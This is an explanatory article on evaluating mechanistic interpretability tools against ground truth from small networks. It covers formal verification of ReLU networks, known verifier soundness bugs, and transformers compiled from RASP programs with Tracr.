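# Testing interpretability methods against formally verified properties of small networks

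## What does it mean to test an interpretability method against a proven property?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look inside a trained network for the parts that produce some behaviour and try to describe what those parts do. In neural network verification, researchers state a rule about a network's outputs, then either prove that the rule holds for every input in a given range or find an input that breaks it. Researchers combine the two fields mostly in small networks, where proofs are feasible and a proven fact can be used to check an interpretability tool's results.

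A *verified property* of a network is a rule that someone has proved the network follows for every input in a stated domain. A *counterexample* is an input in the domain that breaks the rule, and one is enough to refute the rule. A *verifier* is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, typically by tracking ranges of values through the network instead of trying inputs one at a time.

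### Networks, circuits and patching

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network gives better outputs on examples, and nobody decides what a particular neuron will be for.

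Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks of the kind just described, work on each position separately. If h is the stream entering a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and passes on h′ + MLP(h′). Since every component adds its result to the stream, the final state is a sum of contributions, and it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

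A *circuit* is a subset of these components and their connections that is proposed to carry out a behaviour. The *mechanism* is the internal steps that produce the behaviour, and the circuit is a claim about where those steps happen. *Circuit discovery* is the automatic search for circuits.

Most of the evidence for circuits comes from *patching*, which means replacing an internal activation with another value and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the same component's value on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an example using a transformer that correctly labels one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. When the transformer was run on the rain recording with the first MLP's output replaced by its output for the vacuum cleaner, the score for "vacuum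 cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label changed to "vacuum cleaner". Replacing the output of any one of the first three MLPs in this way also changed the label.

A patch of this sort reveals only what differs between the two inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France can locate whatever separates "Rome" from "Paris", but not whatever makes the answer a city, because both prompts share that. An *interchange intervention* is a stricter use of the same operation. The researcher first writes down a program that the network supposedly follows, then checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

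The usual score for a circuit is its *faithfulness*, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is patched. Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity separately. Sufficiency is performance with everything outside the circuit patched, divided by normal performance. Necessity is one minus the same ratio with the circuit itself patched instead. If a network had a spare copy of some mechanism, either copy would have high sufficiency and low necessity.

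Measured faithfulness can mislead, though. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), circuits from human analysts and from most of the automated methods tested preserve much of a model's correct behaviour but often fail to reproduce its errors. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that faithfulness scores can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. Patching the rest of the model changes the inputs that reach the circuit, so a circuit can score higher because it handles these artificial inputs well. They compared equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's behaviour less well on fresh prompts.

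### The missing answer key

Suppose an interpretability method identifies two attention heads as responsible for a behaviour. In an ordinary trained network, there is no known correct answer to check this against, and running a second method only adds another unchecked answer. Sharkey and colleagues describe convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases where different approaches to the same phenomenon led to different explanations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, out of the same concern about how to know whether a new method is a real improvement.

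Neuroscience has this problem too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I processor, which engineers understand down to the last transistor. In one experiment, they lesioned the chip by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few of the remaining transistors mattered to only one game. These transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that a particular game may need, but a naive reader would conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Lesioning a transistor is much the same as setting a network's activation to zero, and we can tell that the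 result is misleading because we already knew how the chip works.

### Where ground truth can come from

*Ground truth* means a fact about a network that someone has established independently of the method being tested. Small networks can provide three forms of ground truth, and much of the confusion about what these tests show comes from treating the three as interchangeable.

One kind of proven property is a behaviour, meaning a property of the network's outputs. For example, a verifier might prove that a network's first output exceeds its second for every input between 0 and 1. The proof may use the weights at every step, but the proven statement is only about the outputs.

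A mechanism can also be known because someone built it. A researcher can write the weights by hand, or use a compiler to turn a short program into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* takes an intermediate approach, training networks by gradient descent under constraints that make their internal computation follow a chosen circuit and stop other parts from affecting the output. The full mechanism is known in all of these networks, but they may not resemble the networks that ordinary training would produce.

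The remaining form is a proven statement about the internal parts of a network that was trained in the normal way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares f(z), the full network's output on input z, with f_C(z), the output when only circuit C computes and everything else is held constant. The verifier stacks the circuit and the full network into one combined network with a shared input, then tries to prove that f_C(z) stays within a tolerance δ of f(z) for every z in a continuous region.

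In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove similar bounds on the gap between a language model's real activations and the simplified stand-ins that researchers often read in their place. For an early layer of GPT-2, an older language model, they could typically certify a gap below 1 in every coordinate when synonyms replaced words in the input. The model's own values changed by about that much under the same rewording. In later layers the certified gap grew until, in their view, the stand-ins no longer supported a meaningful interpretation.

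Even an exact proof about a network's internals can leave more than one explanation possible. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six parts with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One part passes x₂ along. A second computes x₁, a third computes "x₁ or x₂ but not both", and combining those two results also always gives x₂. The network therefore contains two circuits that share no parts, each provably faithful on every input. The problem of *identifiability* is whether evidence can single out one explanation, and it limits what any such proof can settle.

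### The design of a test

A researcher chooses a network small enough that a fact about it can be established by proof or by construction, runs the tool on the network without using that fact, and then scores the tool's output against it. The fact also can't guide the choice of settings. Most tools have settings, such as the threshold above which a component counts as part of the circuit, and a researcher who tunes them until the known circuit appears has used the answer to produce the result.

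Scoring depends on which form of ground truth is available. If the mechanism was built into the network, the scorer can compare the tool's list of parts with the true list and count the misses and false alarms. This tests only whether the tool found the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) criticizes existing collections of networks with known circuits because they evaluate how well a tool locates the parts but leave its explanation of what each part does largely unexamined. If a statement about the network's internals has been proven, the scorer checks whether the tool's claim contradicts it. If a behaviour has been proven, the scorer has to work out what the tool's explanation implies about outputs and compare that with the proof.

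The blog post *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* trains a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), checks every possible subcircuit, and finds that several different ones give perfect answers. It argues that a method that can't find the right circuit in such an easy case is broken, whatever it appears to achieve on a large model. That seems right if the small network is a fair example of what the method is supposed to handle. Success on a small network is much weaker evidence than failure, because the main difficulty may be the size of larger models.

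### A worked example: two ways to compute a maximum

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) in a proof about the limits of some verifiers. The identity also gives about the smallest possible case in which a network's behaviour does not determine its mechanism.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, which can be any real numbers. Its hidden layer has two neurons:

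- p = ReLU(a − b), the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it doesn't
- q = ReLU(b − a), the amount by which b exceeds a, or zero if it doesn't

Two networks, P and Q, share this hidden layer but connect it to the output differently. P outputs b + p and gives q a weight of zero. Q outputs a + q and gives p a weight of zero.

The proof that both networks compute the maximum has two cases. If a ≥ b, then p = a − b and q = 0, so P outputs b + (a − b) = a, and Q outputs a + 0 = a. If a < b, then p = 0 and q = b − a, so P outputs b + 0 = b, and Q outputs a + (b − a) = b. These cases cover every pair of real numbers, so both networks have the verified properties "the output is at least a" and "the output is at least b", and no experiment on their inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

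Patching can distinguish these networks. On the input (5, 3), neuron p has activation 2 and q has 0. On (3, 5), p has 0 and q has 2. Before patching, all the networks in the table below output 5 on both inputs. The third is an even mixture of P and Q and also computes the maximum.

| Network | Output formula | Output on (5, 3) with p set to zero | Output on (3, 5) with q set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
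| P | b + p | 3 | 5 |
| Q | a + q | 5 | 3 |
| Even mixture | ½(a + b) + ½(p + q) | 4 | 4 |

For every number t, the formula t(b + p) + (1 − t)(a + q) also gives the maximum, so infinitely many ways of dividing the computation between the two neurons produce the same proven behaviour.

Suppose someone asks a tool which neuron keeps the output from falling below a. For P the right answer is p, because without it the output is just b, which is too low whenever a is larger. For Q the right answer is neither neuron, because a reaches the output directly and q, being a ReLU, can only add to it. A tool that named p in both cases would be wrong about Q. The proof that the output is at least a would not expose the mistake, since it holds for both networks. A proven internal statement would expose it, such as that p cannot affect Q's output because its output weight is zero.

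The choice of inputs matters here as well. A researcher who tested P only on cases where b is larger would find p at zero throughout, set it to zero, see no change and conclude that P does not use it. Copying in a value from another run avoids that trap. On the input (9, 1), p has activation 8. Put that into P's run on (3, 5) and the output jumps from 5 to 13, while Q still outputs 5. (The 13 is also a small reminder that a patched network may do things the intact one never would.)

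Training produces such differences without anyone designing them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each was trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The study then used interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the running answer at least 90% of the time. That set had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

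They also built two noisy networks, one with loops and one a plain chain, whose outputs have identical statistics at the moment of response. They proved that trials which only set the input and read the output at that moment can't provide evidence about which network is which, however many are run. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### What a proof of behaviour can refute

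A proof about outputs can still test an explanation of a mechanism, because such an explanation usually implies something about outputs. If it implies an output that a verified property rules out, on even one input in the domain, the explanation is false. For example, if a tool reports that network P passes b straight through and that p is inactive noise, this implies an output of 3 on (5, 3). The property "at least a" requires an output of at least 5, so the explanation is false.

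Running the network once is enough to check a claim about a particular input, such as (5, 3). A proof is more useful when the claim doesn't specify which input to check. Suppose someone suspects that a rare combination of inputs shuts p off and lets P's output drop below a. A million test runs without a failure can't rule this out, because the next input might fail, but the proof rules it out for the whole domain.

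A counterexample can refute an explanation. Suppose a trained network's output is very close to the maximum of its two inputs, but a verifier finds an input, say (5, 3), on which it outputs 4.97. Then the explanation "this network computes max(a, b)" is not exactly true. It may still be approximately true, but whoever proposed it now has to say how close the approximation is.

The more functions a verified property rules out, the more explanations it can refute. If a network with inputs a and b is proven to output at least a and at least b, it could still compute the maximum plus one, or |a| + |b|, so the proof refutes neither explanation. Proving that the output also always equals one of the inputs leaves only the maximum, which refutes every explanation that implies a different output. Two explanations that both give the maximum would still remain: the network could start from b and add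 any amount by which a exceeds b, or start from a and add any amount by which b exceeds a. Choosing between them requires inspecting the weights or patching activations.

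## How is a property of a small network proved or refuted?

A verification query consists of an input region, such as every number between −1 and 2, and an output condition, which the network's output should satisfy for every input in that region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the general form as "h(x) > 0 for every x in C", where C is the region and h(x) is a number calculated from the network's output f(x). For example, h(x) = 1 − f(x) expresses the condition that the output stays below 1.

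Many published queries concern robustness. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Researchers take an image that the network classifies correctly, allow every pixel to change by up to some small amount ε, and ask whether the correct class keeps the highest score under every such change. Here h is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

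A verifier can report that the property holds, return a counterexample, or stop without a result, usually because it has run out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that the property holds is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so its reliability depends on how the verifier reached it.

### Checking every input

If the region is finite, the simplest method is to run the network on every input in it. A network with ten binary inputs has 1,024 possible inputs, and even a function of one 32-bit number has at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion), which is manageable. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used this brute-force method to establish the right answers for activation functions and other small pieces of network code.

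Checking every possible input needs no theory, and it tests what the computer actually does, including rounding. But two 32-bit inputs can form 2⁶⁴ pairs of values, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 500 years.

### Splitting a network into cases

The structure of ReLU networks makes enumeration unnecessary. Each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula.

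Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2. It clips its input, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1. The two neurons switch on at x = 0 and x = 1, which gives three cases:

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The remaining combination, with the first neuron off and the second on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. So the table covers every possible case, and it proves that f stays between 0 and 1. The stronger claim that f is always below 1 is false. A counterexample is x = 1.5, where f(1.5) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

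In a larger network, each on/off pattern gives a linear program (a problem with a linear formula and linear inequalities), which standard software solves quickly. But n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns. Manino and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. One set of test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difficulty. Its creator turned random logic formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

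Practical methods try to avoid checking most of the patterns. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing. Marabou is its successor. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, also records combinations of neuron states that lead to a contradiction, such as "first neuron off, second neuron on" in the clipping network, and skips every later pattern that contains one.

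Another exact method hands the case-splitting to a general-purpose optimizer. Suppose a neuron's input s lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Call its output z, and add a variable a that must be 0 or 1. These four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force z = s if a = 1 and z = 0 if a = 0. The optimizer can then search for the lowest value of h, or for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it.

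### Bounding before splitting

Calculating a rough range for the output, and splitting only if that range is too wide, often takes less computation. The simplest way to calculate a range is interval arithmetic. In the clipping network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove anything useful, because the calculation treats the two neurons as unrelated although both depend on x. An output of −1 would require the first neuron to be at 0 while the second is at 1, which no input can produce.

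Linear bounds keep track of x. If a ReLU's input s runs from l to u and crosses zero, its output lies below the straight line u(s − l)/(u − l) and above the line αs, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the clipping network this gives:

- ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3
- ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1)

Subtracting the two bounds gives f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1). With α = 2/3, the x terms cancel and the upper bound is 4/3. The same method, with a slope of 1/3 for the lower line on ReLU(x), gives a lower bound of −1/3. This narrows the range from [−1, 2] to [−1/3, 4/3], which is still too wide to prove that f stays in [0, 1].

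We can now split at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off, so f = 0. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) = x, and the second neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its output lies between x − 1 and x/2. Hence f is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is nonnegative because x ≥ 0. This completes the proof with one split, whereas the case table needed two.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier discards each piece whose bounds already prove the property and splits the others again. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, processes many pieces at once on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds and uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to include the conditions created by each split in the calculation. For smaller networks, it can also use the exact 0-or-1 encoding.

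### False proofs

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. The mathematics behind most verifiers guarantees this, but the software can contain mistakes. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image-classifying transformers, called vision transformers. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with how Marabou used an external solver. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the competition provided no direct evidence against the claims.

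Zhou and colleagues built networks with planted failures. They chose a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks, which are programs that search for misclassified inputs, so that it would classify the rest of the region correctly. They kept a planted failure only if strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, could not find a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any verifier that reported a proof for one of these cases was wrong.

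α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did so. On one network with nine planted failures, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine when they split on neurons. Both used the same software library to calculate bounds, and the library mishandled average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The code assumed that the window always moves by its own width, which wasn't true in these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown.

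Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code. But none of the verifiers gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants proven facts about small ReLU networks, although a verifier can also avoid false proofs by failing to answer. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it also found none of the planted failures.

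### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the reverse and designed networks whose robustness follows from a short argument on paper. One design uses pairs of neurons in the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where b is larger than c. This difference can't be negative because ReLU never decreases. The clipping network is the case b = 0, c = −1. As in that example, a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately can get a negative lower bound, and the error grows as more pairs are added. On 46 networks of this kind, the best of five verifiers proved 36 robust within ten minutes each.

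Across all 225 test problems, Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. In one test, they used an optimizer to calculate exactly how far an input could move before the network misclassified it, then ran the verifiers on a region 99.9% of that size. Several reported counterexamples, although the region contained none.

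Troxell and colleagues also tried regions slightly larger than the exact limit, where a counterexample must exist, and found a more serious bug in a popular verifier that they do not name. Suppose the correct class is A, and the network fails if either B or C beats it. The verifier checked B and C in turn but could return only the result of the last check. If B could beat A but C could not, it reported that the network was robust. The developers fixed the bug after they reported it.

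The answers to these test problems are not all equally certain. For the paired neurons, two lines of algebra prove robustness. For 22 networks built from polynomials, Troxell and colleagues instead ran a numerical search from 50 random starts for a point in the region where the classification changes, and kept the problem if they found none. That is good evidence of robustness but not a proof. The exact-limit problems depend on an optimizer, which also works with limited precision, so a disagreement very close to the limit does not always mean the verifier is wrong.

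### Tolerances and rounding

Computers round numbers, so verifiers and competition judges have usually allowed some tolerance when they compare an output with a limit. This tolerance can cause a true claim to be refuted. For example, the clipping network's output always stays below 1.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.5 would count as a counterexample because its output of 1 is within 0.0001 of the limit. One verifier could then prove the claim while another refuted it, and the judges could accept both answers.

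Ladner and colleagues changed the competition rules in 2026 for this reason. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region, and the judges run the network on it themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the condition exactly, the judges accept the counterexample. If it does so only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the judges don't use the result to penalize verifiers that reported a proof.

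Even without a tolerance, a proof about real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x over the real numbers. It can fall in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

The clipping network has a similar problem if we extend its region. In real arithmetic, f(x) = 1 whenever x is at least 1. But 32-bit floating point can't represent 99,999,999, so at x = 100,000,000 the computer rounds x − 1 up to x, and the network outputs 0. The proof still holds between −1 and 2, because both subtractions are exact for x from 1 to 2.

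Rounding also depends on the order of operations, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ slightly, and different software may add the same numbers in different orders. One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight verifiers designed for ordinary software, on 912 programs ranging from a single activation function to a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. For now, it is more practical to choose properties that hold with a margin much larger than any plausible rounding error.

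### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. It received no penalties, while eight of the other verifiers received at least one for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one, on a set of problems modelled on those of Zhou and colleagues.

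The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification, fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classification, convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classification, convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
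| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The aircraft networks, with 300 neurons each, show how much verifiers have improved. Verifying these properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier has to approximate or split only for neurons that can switch between on and off within the input region, and a small region can leave most neurons in a huge network fixed. In some VGGNet16 problems, for instance, only one pixel changes. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets exclude problems that a simple bounding method could solve.

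Transformers are hard to verify even at small sizes. Those in the competition have two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, and simpler normalization than usual. Their attention layers multiply variables together and apply smooth functions such as the exponential, so splitting ReLUs into cases isn't enough to make the network linear.

The transformer results also carry the same risk as in 2023. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, so it is unclear whether ACT's result is a real advance.

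## How can a network be built so that its mechanism is known?

A proof about a network's outputs does not establish its mechanism, as networks P and Q showed. The most direct way to know the mechanism is to choose it in advance, either by compiling a program into the network's weights or by training the network to follow a chosen circuit.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every RASP variable is a sequence with one value per position in the input. Programs start from two such sequences, "tokens" (the input itself) and "indices" (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on).

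Elementwise operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there. On the input "hello", for example, 3 × indices gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. These operations correspond to MLPs.

Select and aggregate together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares positions in pairs and marks which ones each position should draw on. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the marked positions. If select marks positions 0 and 1 for position 2, and the sequence begins 10, 20, 30, the new value at position 2 is 15.

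The program frac_prevs, which calculates the running fraction of tokens that are "x", uses all of these operations:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` puts a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages is_x over the marked positions.

On the input x, a, c, x, the program gives the following values.

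| Position | Token | is_x | Marked positions | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, but did not specify the weights. They trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best network for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy, but they recorded a full match with the program's attention patterns on only one task. For sorting, even a network with one layer fewer than the program needs did well, apparently by counting how often each token occurs. So a RASP program for a task is weak evidence about how a trained transformer performs it, and knowing that a network follows the program requires building the program into its weights.

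### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that builds networks with known mechanisms. The compiler first traces which of a program's operations depend on which others. In the program `frac_prevs`, `is_x` depends on the tokens, and the final average depends on `is_x` and the positions.

Next, the compiler works out which values each variable can take. The vocabulary and maximum length are fixed, so every variable has finitely many values. With four positions, for example, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. Tracr uses simple rules that never miss a possible value but sometimes include impossible ones. If such a method treated the two inputs to "indices − indices" as unrelated, it might list every integer from −3 to 3, although the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide for the same reason.

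These lists determine how many directions each variable needs in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is stored as the magnitude along that direction. No two variables share a direction, and each variable keeps the same directions through every layer. The compiled frac_prevs network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

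Tracr then turns each operation into part of the network. An elementwise operation on categorical values becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table. For is_x, the MLP only has to read the direction for "the token is x" and write a 1 into the direction for is_x. For numerical inputs, the MLP divides the range into small intervals and assigns an output to each.

A select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head. A head gives each position j a score sⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

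weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over all positions)

RASP requires equal weights on the marked positions and zero on the rest, but softmax never gives exactly zero. Tracr gets very close by using large differences between scores. With the default settings, a marked position scores 100 and an unmarked one 0, so an unmarked position gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a marked one. A special marker at the beginning of the sequence scores 50, so it receives nearly all the weight when nothing else is marked and almost none otherwise. In frac_prevs, this makes the answer at position 0 about 2 × 10⁻²² less than the correct value of 1, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

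The same marker can be used to count marked positions. If a head always includes the marker in its average, and the value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, then w marked positions produce an average of x = 1/(1 + w). The next MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. Tracr's sorting program uses this to count how many tokens are no larger than a given one, which determines where that token belongs in the sorted order.

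Finally, the compiler assigns the pieces to layers. It places each piece according to the longest chain of operations leading to it, and combines pieces that can run in parallel. The frac_prevs program needs one MLP followed by one head. Since Tracr's transformers always start with attention and end with an MLP, the compiled network has an attention step that does nothing, the MLP for is_x, the head that averages, and another MLP that does nothing.

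### What compilation guarantees

For a compiled network, the researcher knows which head performs each selection, which directions hold each variable and which parts are idle. This knowledge comes from how the network was built, so it does not depend on any interpretability tool. Tracr disallows most combinations of selectors, such as "marked by A or marked by B", partly to keep a one-to-one match between selectors and heads.

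Knowing the mechanism this way depends on the compiler being correct. Lindner and colleagues explain why each step should work, but they do not prove that Tracr turns every allowed RASP program into equivalent weights. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof, checked by computer. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents ported CompCert to the proof checker Lean in six weeks, so a verified compiler for RASP may now be a fairly modest project.

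There are practical reasons to check that compiled weights match the source program. The Tracr compiler does not convert certain programs to equivalent weights, so it comes with a validator that filters them out. Lindner and colleagues also thank a reader for finding a mistake in an earlier draft's construction for combining two selectors with "and".

Theorems about a programming language do not show that its compiler is correct. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a theorem about C-RASP, a variant of RASP. A C-RASP program of depth k can define a formal language (a set of strings) exactly when some transformer of depth k with fixed-precision numbers can recognize it. The theorem establishes that a suitable transformer exists, but a compiler could still produce the wrong one.

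A single small network does not need a general proof because its domain is finite. With four possible tokens and up to four positions, frac_prevs has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) checks two Tracr networks this way, which are a compiled counterpart to P and Q. Both implement the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b", one directly and the other through separate intermediate steps. They agreed at all 98 output positions across the 30 possible sequences of one to four binary tokens.

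A researcher could check the internal labels by recording every labelled variable during the same runs and comparing it with the program's value, since matching outputs don't verify the labels. Lžičař instead tested the labels of four intermediate computations by removing the pair of directions that the compiler had assigned to each and measuring how the output scores changed. He then tried to reproduce each change by adjusting candidate pairs, and tested each fit on sequences he hadn't used for fitting. On an error scale where 0 is perfect, the compiler's pair scored below 10⁻¹⁵. Every wrong pair taken from the compiler's labels scored at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs scored between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the computation. The compiler's pair had an advantage because the change to be reproduced came from removing that pair. At the network's final computation, all 500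 random pairs did as well as the correct one, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

### Getting language models to write the programs

A useful benchmark needs many compiled networks, but RASP is awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) chose 121 simple algorithms and asked a version of GPT-4 to program them in RASP. It got 49 right, and they wrote the remaining programs by hand. They set aside 20 programs as examples and used the other 101 to test several language models.

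A program had to run without errors, give the right outputs on 1,000 random inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile into a transformer that agreed with it on the same inputs. With 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 57 of the 101 programs. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was mainly in writing RASP. Most of its successes were on easy programs, and its score fell from 0.56 to 0.29 when Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by its number of RASP operations.

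These results are for models from 2024 and provide little evidence of what current models could do. The five checks remain more useful because they make it fairly unimportant who wrote the program, but they are weaker than running every input. TracrBench uses lists of up to ten elements, and even a five-symbol vocabulary allows almost ten million lists of length ten, so 1,000 random ones could easily miss a rare error.

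### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero. Each variable has its own directions, even in layers that do not use it, whereas trained networks probably reuse directions. These directions line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can often read a variable straight from the activations. Tracr assigns layers by rule of thumb, so the network may have more layers than the computation needs.

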